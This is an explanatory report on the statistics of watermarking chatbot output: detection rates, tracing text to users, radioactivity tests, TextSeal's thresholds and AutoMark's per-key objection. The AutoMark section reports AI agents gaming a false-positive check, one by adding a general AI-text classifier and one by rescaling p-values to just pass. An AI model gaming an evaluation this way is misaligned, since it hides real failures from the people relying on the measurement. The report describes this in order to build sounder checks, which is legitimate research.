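To measure the true-positive rate, Fernandez and colleagues had Guanaco-7B, a chatbot built on Meta's first LLaMA model, answer 1,000 prompts ten times with each watermark. They flagged an answer if its p-value was below one in 100,000. They also tested the detector on answers after replacing each token at random with probability 30%. For Gumbel-max, they varied the watermark's strength by changing the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random when raised.

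| Watermark | Window of 1 token | Same, after edits | Window of 4 tokens | Same, after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list, $\delta = 2$ | 41% | 5% | 44% | 0% |
| Green-list, $\delta = 3$ | 77% | 30% | 76% | 3% |
| Green-list, $\delta = 4$ | 88% | 58% | 88% | 14% |
| Gumbel-max, temperature 0.8 | 35% | 4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gumbel-max, temperature 1.0 | 66% | 20% | 71% | 6% |
| Gumbel-max, temperature 1.1 | 77% | 36% | 80% | 18% |

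These detection rates are much lower than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for $\delta = 2$ at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. The exact test accounts for little of the difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used news-like passages of 200 tokens and put half the vocabulary on the green list. The chatbot's answers varied in length, with about 150 scored tokens on average, and the next token was often more predictable.

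The window length matters most after editing. A token still carries the watermark only if it and its whole window are unchanged. With 30% of tokens replaced, 49% of tokens still carry the watermark for a window of one, and 17% for a window of four. The watermark would survive edits best with an empty window, but that made the model repeat itself so much that the researchers called the answers unusable.

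Stronger watermarks also change the text more. Fernandez and colleagues found that watermarking did little damage to three LLaMA models' scores on question answering, maths and coding benchmarks. Gumbel-max barely changed the average score, while the green list lowered it from 20.5 to 19.1 for the smallest model and from 32.6 to about 32 for the largest. But they ran the green-list benchmarks at $\delta = 1$, and at that strength the detector had detected at most 2% of the chatbot's answers. The benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the quality of text with a green-list watermark strong enough to detect in a short answer.

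A detector that can run the model itself has more to work with. It knows how likely each token was, so it can compute the score that best separates watermarked from clean text. For Gumbel-max this is

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{p_t} - 1\right)\ln r_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the token at position $t$. Its p-value has no simple formula, only an upper bound. On untouched watermarked text the bound was extremely low, but any editing raised it to the level of the ordinary test or above. The detector also needs the original prompt, or something close to it, to recover the probabilities.

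### Tracing a text to one of many users

As with images, a company can trace a text to the customer who generated it by giving each of $M$ users a separate key. It tests the text with all of them and picks the user with the lowest p-value, $p$. The p-value for the whole search is

$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1-p)^M,$$

which is close to $Mp$ when $p$ is tiny. With 100,000 users and a global false-positive rate of one in a million, the best key has to reach a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. On 100 tokens with a quarter green, this raises the threshold from 48 green tokens for a single key to 58. A text of fewer than 19 tokens can never reach it, even if every token is green. The formula assumes that the keys' scores are independent, but this hardly matters here, because the chance that any of $M$ keys passes is never more than $M$ times the chance for one. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False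 Detection Problem* (2025) likewise derives a false-positive bound that rises with the number of keys.

Testing 100,000 keys separately would be slow, so Fernandez and colleagues generate one long list of random numbers per context window and give user number $m$ the same list shifted by $m$ places. For each token, the detector shifts the list according to that token and adds it to a running total. Entry $m$ of the final total is user $m$'s score.

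They simulated 1,000 users with 100 watermarked texts each, 149 tokens long on average, and added users without any texts to reach larger numbers. The detector named the right user for this share of texts, at a global false-positive rate of one in a million:

| Number of users | Green-list | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 61% |
| 100 | 64% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 46% |

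According to the paper's text, the detector finds the source 50% of the time among 100,000 users, but the paper's table stops at 10,000. Fernandez reprints both in his thesis without reconciling them. The table's figures fall by four or five percentage points with each tenfold increase in users, so 50% is plausible for the green list at 100,000 users, while Gumbel-max would be nearer 41%.

The researchers saw no case at this scale in which the detector flagged a watermarked text and named the wrong user. This is expected, because a wrong user's key passes the threshold by chance for only about one text in a million. Most errors are watermarked texts that the detector missed, and all these figures are for unedited texts. A low p-value does not rule out a forged watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues describe how attackers can learn from a model's watermarked output to write text that passes the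 detector.

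## Later tests, peer review and an outside audit

Researchers can also use the exact tests on a language model instead of a text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez, Furon and two colleagues (2024) tested whether a model had learned from another model's watermarked output. They call the trace that this output leaves in the new model radioactivity. Developers often train on a competitor's chatbot answers because good human-written examples are expensive, and the competitor may want to prove it.

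### Testing a model for watermarked training data

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model did not train on text with this key's watermark. In that case, nothing in the model depends on the key, so the number of green tokens among distinct window-token pairs follows the same binomial distribution as in human text. A model that did train on the watermarked text picks green tokens slightly more often, at least after windows in its training data.

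If the tester can only send prompts to the suspect model, the tester scores its answers. If the model's weights are open, the tester can run a stronger test by feeding the model a long text and scoring its most likely next token at each position, regardless of which token actually comes next in the text. Output from the watermarked model works best as the text because it contains many windows that would have appeared in the suspect model's training data.

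The trace is faint, but the tester can collect as many predictions as needed. With a quarter of the vocabulary green and 100,000 scored tokens, a green share of 25.6% gives a p-value of about one in 100,000. With a million tokens, a share of 25.2% is enough.

A test this sensitive also picks up very small biases, so it has to leave out two kinds of tokens. The first is repeats, which have to be removed across the whole collection of texts because a common phrase can recur in thousands of them. The second is tokens that the model may have copied from its input. Suppose a watermarked text mentions the town of Port Elmsworth twice, and the watermarked model chose "Elm" the first time partly because it was green after "Port". A model never trained on watermarked text will still predict "Elm" at the second mention because the first is in its input, and the test would count a green token that came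 from the tester's own text. The test therefore skips a token if its window has already appeared in the model's input.

Sander and colleagues obtained p-values below one in 100,000 on models with open weights when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The strength of the trace also depended on how robust the watermark was and how the developer fine-tuned the model. A low p-value is evidence that the model trained on watermarked text, but not that anyone copied a competitor on purpose, because chatbot answers end up on public web pages and a developer who collects those pages will collect the watermark too.

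*TextSeal* lists several later applications of the same idea. In 2025, for example, Sander and others used it to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, selected the radioactivity paper as a spotlight in 2024. The reviews, hosted on OpenReview, were not accessible, and the spotlight alone doesn't show what the reviewers thought of the p-values.

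### Approximate p-values in TextSeal

Fernandez and colleagues at Meta published TextSeal in May 2026, without Furon. It builds on the Gumbel-max watermark, but its most sensitive detector does not use the exact formula.

Plain Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt. TextSeal avoids this by choosing at random between two secret keys for each token. By default, it picks the second key with a probability $\alpha$ of 10%. The detector can't determine which key produced a token, so it computes both scores and averages them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It can also weight the tokens by how uncertain a small helper model's predictions are at each position, because predictable tokens carry little signal. These weights $w_i$ run from 0.1 for the most predictable token in the text to 1 for the least predictable.

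In clean text, the total is now a sum of exponential variables of different sizes, which no longer follows the simple Gamma distribution. An exact formula exists, but rounding errors make it unreliable when some of the weights are close together. A bell curve again gets the tail wrong. *TextSeal* therefore uses the Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance as the sum:

$$\text{shape} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\theta \sum w_i^2}, \qquad \text{scale} = \frac{\theta \sum w_i^2}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \theta = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2.$$

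Far enough into the tail, this approximation gives p-values that are too low. The extreme tail of the true sum depends on the tokens with the largest weights, but the fitted scale averages over all tokens, so the fitted tail eventually falls too fast. At ordinary levels the error is small. With a single key and 200 tokens, half with weight 1 and half with weight 0.1, a stated p-value of one in a million should be about 1.2 in a million.

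Sander, Fernandez and their colleagues checked the detectors on one million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured false-positive rates of the unweighted tests closely matched the stated rates down to about one in 10,000. At that rate, the expected number of flagged passages is 100, give or take about 20 by chance. The researchers also describe the weighted test as well calibrated, and report that no measured rate exceeded the stated one.

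TextSeal needs p-values far below one in 10,000 when it looks for a watermarked passage inside a long document. Its detector tries windows of 50 tokens, 100, 200 and so on, each overlapping the next by half, which makes about $M = 4n/50$ windows in a document of $n$ tokens. Testing so many windows gives chance many opportunities, so the detector multiplies the p-values to compensate:

- It leaves the p-value of the whole text as it is.
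- It multiplies the p-value of the best single window by $M$.
- It multiplies the combined p-value of $y$ separate passages by $\binom{M}{y}$, the number of ways to choose them, and by 5, the largest number of passages it looks for.
- It takes the lowest of the three results and multiplies it by 3.

Like the correction for tracing a text to one of many users, these corrections are safe even if the tests are not independent, provided the p-values that go into them are valid. But they require very small p-values. A document of 12,000 tokens has about 960 windows. To keep its overall false-positive rate at one in a thousand, a single window needs a p-value of about 3.5 in ten million, and five passages together need about $10^{-17}$. Both are far below the one in 10,000 that the Wikipedia check could confirm, and in the region where the fitted Gamma tail eventually becomes too light.

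The search finds watermarks that a test of the whole text misses. With 400 watermarked tokens inside ordinary Wikipedia text, the whole-text test no longer detected the watermark at a 1% threshold once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave p-values below one in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens. In an 8,000-token document, it worked when the watermarked text was split into three fragments but did poorly with five fragments of about 80 tokens each.

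After TextSeal flags a document, it drops the corrections and highlights the sentences that look watermarked. The false-positive rate applies to the whole document, so a teacher who accuses a student over one highlighted sentence can't rely on that rate.

### Empirical thresholds in TextSeal2

TextSeal2 followed in October 2026, again without Furon. It merges the two keys instead of alternating between them. It converts each key's random number for a token into a draw from a bell curve, adds the two draws and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives another draw from the same bell curve. It then mixes in fresh random noise to keep the answers varied. The detector reconstructs the merged value without the noise, and in clean text the score is exponential with mean 1. The unweighted test is therefore exact again, provided the keyed numbers behave like real random ones.

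TextSeal's keyed numbers fell slightly short of that. According to Sander and colleagues, its generator could return only 8,191 different values and produced a slight correlation between the two keys. TextSeal2's generator can return many more values.

Even so, Sander and colleagues did not use the formula to set the thresholds in their experiments, arguing that "no closed-form null is exact in practice". They scored 10,000 unwatermarked answers with ten keys each, giving 100,000 p-values per detector, and set each threshold so that 0.1% of the p-values fell below it. The formulas were still nearly right. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rates for the main detectors were between 0.08% and 0.13%. Only about 100 flags were expected per detector, so sampling error could explain much of that spread.

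This works well for comparing watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, and with equally varied answers, TextSeal2 caught 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal, depending on the language model. But 100,000 p-values are too few to set a threshold for a rate of one in a million, so a company that wants such a rate still has to rely on the formula.

### AutoMark's objection

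In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) of ETH Zurich asked AI agents to invent better text watermarks. An agent can make a watermark look more robust by having its detector flag more unwatermarked texts, so the researchers needed an automatic way to reject detectors with bad false-positive rates.

Their early attempts show that a simple check proves little. They first measured false positives on 5,000 English human texts with one fixed key. One agent added a classifier that recognised AI-written text in general. Its detector passed, but at a stated false-positive rate of 1% it flagged 31% of unwatermarked chatbot answers. Another agent found that the fifth-lowest p-value among the human texts was 0.0069, and rescaled its p-values so that any below 0.0066 became less than 0.001. Only four human texts then had p-values below 0.001, one fewer than the check allowed.

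Gloaguen and colleagues then formulated two conditions. Write $P_\xi(\omega)$ for the p-value that the detector gives text $\omega$ under key $\xi$. The first condition is that, for every text and every threshold $\alpha$,

$$\Pr_\xi[P_\xi(\omega) \le \alpha] \le \alpha.$$

This is the random-key guarantee that the exact tests provide. It holds on average over keys, but a particular key can still give a high false-positive rate. In the last-token example, a detector uses the key to sort the vocabulary at random into 100 classes and flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Any given text has a one in 100 chance of being flagged over the random choice of key, so the guarantee holds. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human texts.

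The second condition therefore concerns individual keys. For every distribution $\mathcal{H}_0$ of unwatermarked texts and every $\alpha$,

$$\Pr_\xi\Big[\Pr_{\Omega \sim \mathcal{H}_0}[P_\xi(\Omega) \le \alpha] > \alpha\Big] \le \beta.$$

The inner probability is one key's false-positive rate on that kind of text. With $\beta = 5\%$, at most one key in 20 may exceed the stated rate.

This limits the share of keys that are bad, but not how many texts a bad key flags. If every text ended in a full stop, the last-token detector would flag all of them under one key in 100, and a $\beta$ of 5% allows that. The detector fails the condition on more varied texts. If 50 different last tokens are equally common, about 39% of keys put at least one of them in the first class and so flag at least 2% of texts. The condition also applies to each kind of text separately, so a key that is fine for English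 news may be bad for Hindi recipes.

Strictly speaking, an exact test will usually fail the condition. Its false-positive rates average exactly $\alpha$ over all keys, so if they vary evenly around that average, about half the keys have rates above $\alpha$, even if only slightly. To meet the condition, a test needs some slack below $\alpha$, which exact tests by design don't have.

The practical check is less strict. Gloaguen and colleagues drew 1,000 keys and tested each on 20,000 unwatermarked texts of 512 tokens, half of them chatbot answers and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages. They marked a key as suspicious if it flagged more texts than a sound key would in 99% of cases. At a stated false-positive rate of 1%, that means flagging about 1.17% or more of the texts. A watermark failed if significantly more keys were suspicious than a $\beta$ of 5% and chance could explain, or roughly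 90 of the 1,000.

The tested versions of Gumbel-max and SynthID, Google's text watermark, failed this check, while TextSeal passed. The Gumbel-max result is not direct evidence against Fernandez and Furon's test, because Gloaguen and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of the keyed numbers with a uniform one instead of adding up scores and using the Gamma formula. For SynthID they used a normal approximation. They say only that the failures slightly inflated the two watermarks' measured robustness. The check covered stated rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and TextSeal's pass means only that it found no violation at those rates.

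### The cost of a guarantee for each key

Any detector that meets the first condition can be made to meet the second by multiplying its p-values by $1/\beta$, or 20 for a $\beta$ of 5%. The detector then flags a text only if the original p-value was at most $\alpha\beta$, so by the first condition, the false-positive rate averaged over keys is at most $\alpha\beta$. At most a fraction $\beta$ of the keys can therefore have a rate above $\alpha$, because otherwise the average would exceed $\alpha\beta$ (Markov's inequality). The only assumption about the texts is that their authors wrote them without knowing the key.

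Applying the factor of 20 makes detectors miss more watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues compared it with the smallest factor that passed their practical check. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of paraphrased watermarked texts that the detectors caught fell by an average of 16.3 percentage points with the factor of 20, and from 83% to 70% for the best watermark from one of the agents. The smallest passing factor was at most 1.08 for all but one of the agents' 52 submissions, and using it lowered the share caught by at most 2.5 points compared with no correction. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore consider the full factor overly conservative in many cases.

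The factor matters less for unedited text with a strong watermark. In the exact Gumbel-max test on 100 tokens, unwatermarked text scores 100 on average. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the factor raises the required score from about 155 to 163, which a somewhat longer text makes up for.

TextSeal2 doesn't answer the objection. It borrows AutoMark's idea of mixing in noise, but doesn't apply the factor of 20 or discuss the second condition. Sander and colleagues pooled the p-values from their ten keys because "Keys are interchangeable on unwatermarked text". That is true before anyone draws a key, but the objection is about what happens afterwards. The paper gives no rates for single keys, so a high rate for one key could go unnoticed in the pooled figures. TextSeal's pass doesn't answer the objection either, because TextSeal2 scores tokens differently.

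A company can check its own key by scoring a few million unwatermarked texts with it and drawing a new key if the false-positive rate is too high. This check covers only the kinds of text in the sample and rates down to about one in a million. For lower rates, the factor of $1/\beta$ still limits the chance of drawing a bad key.
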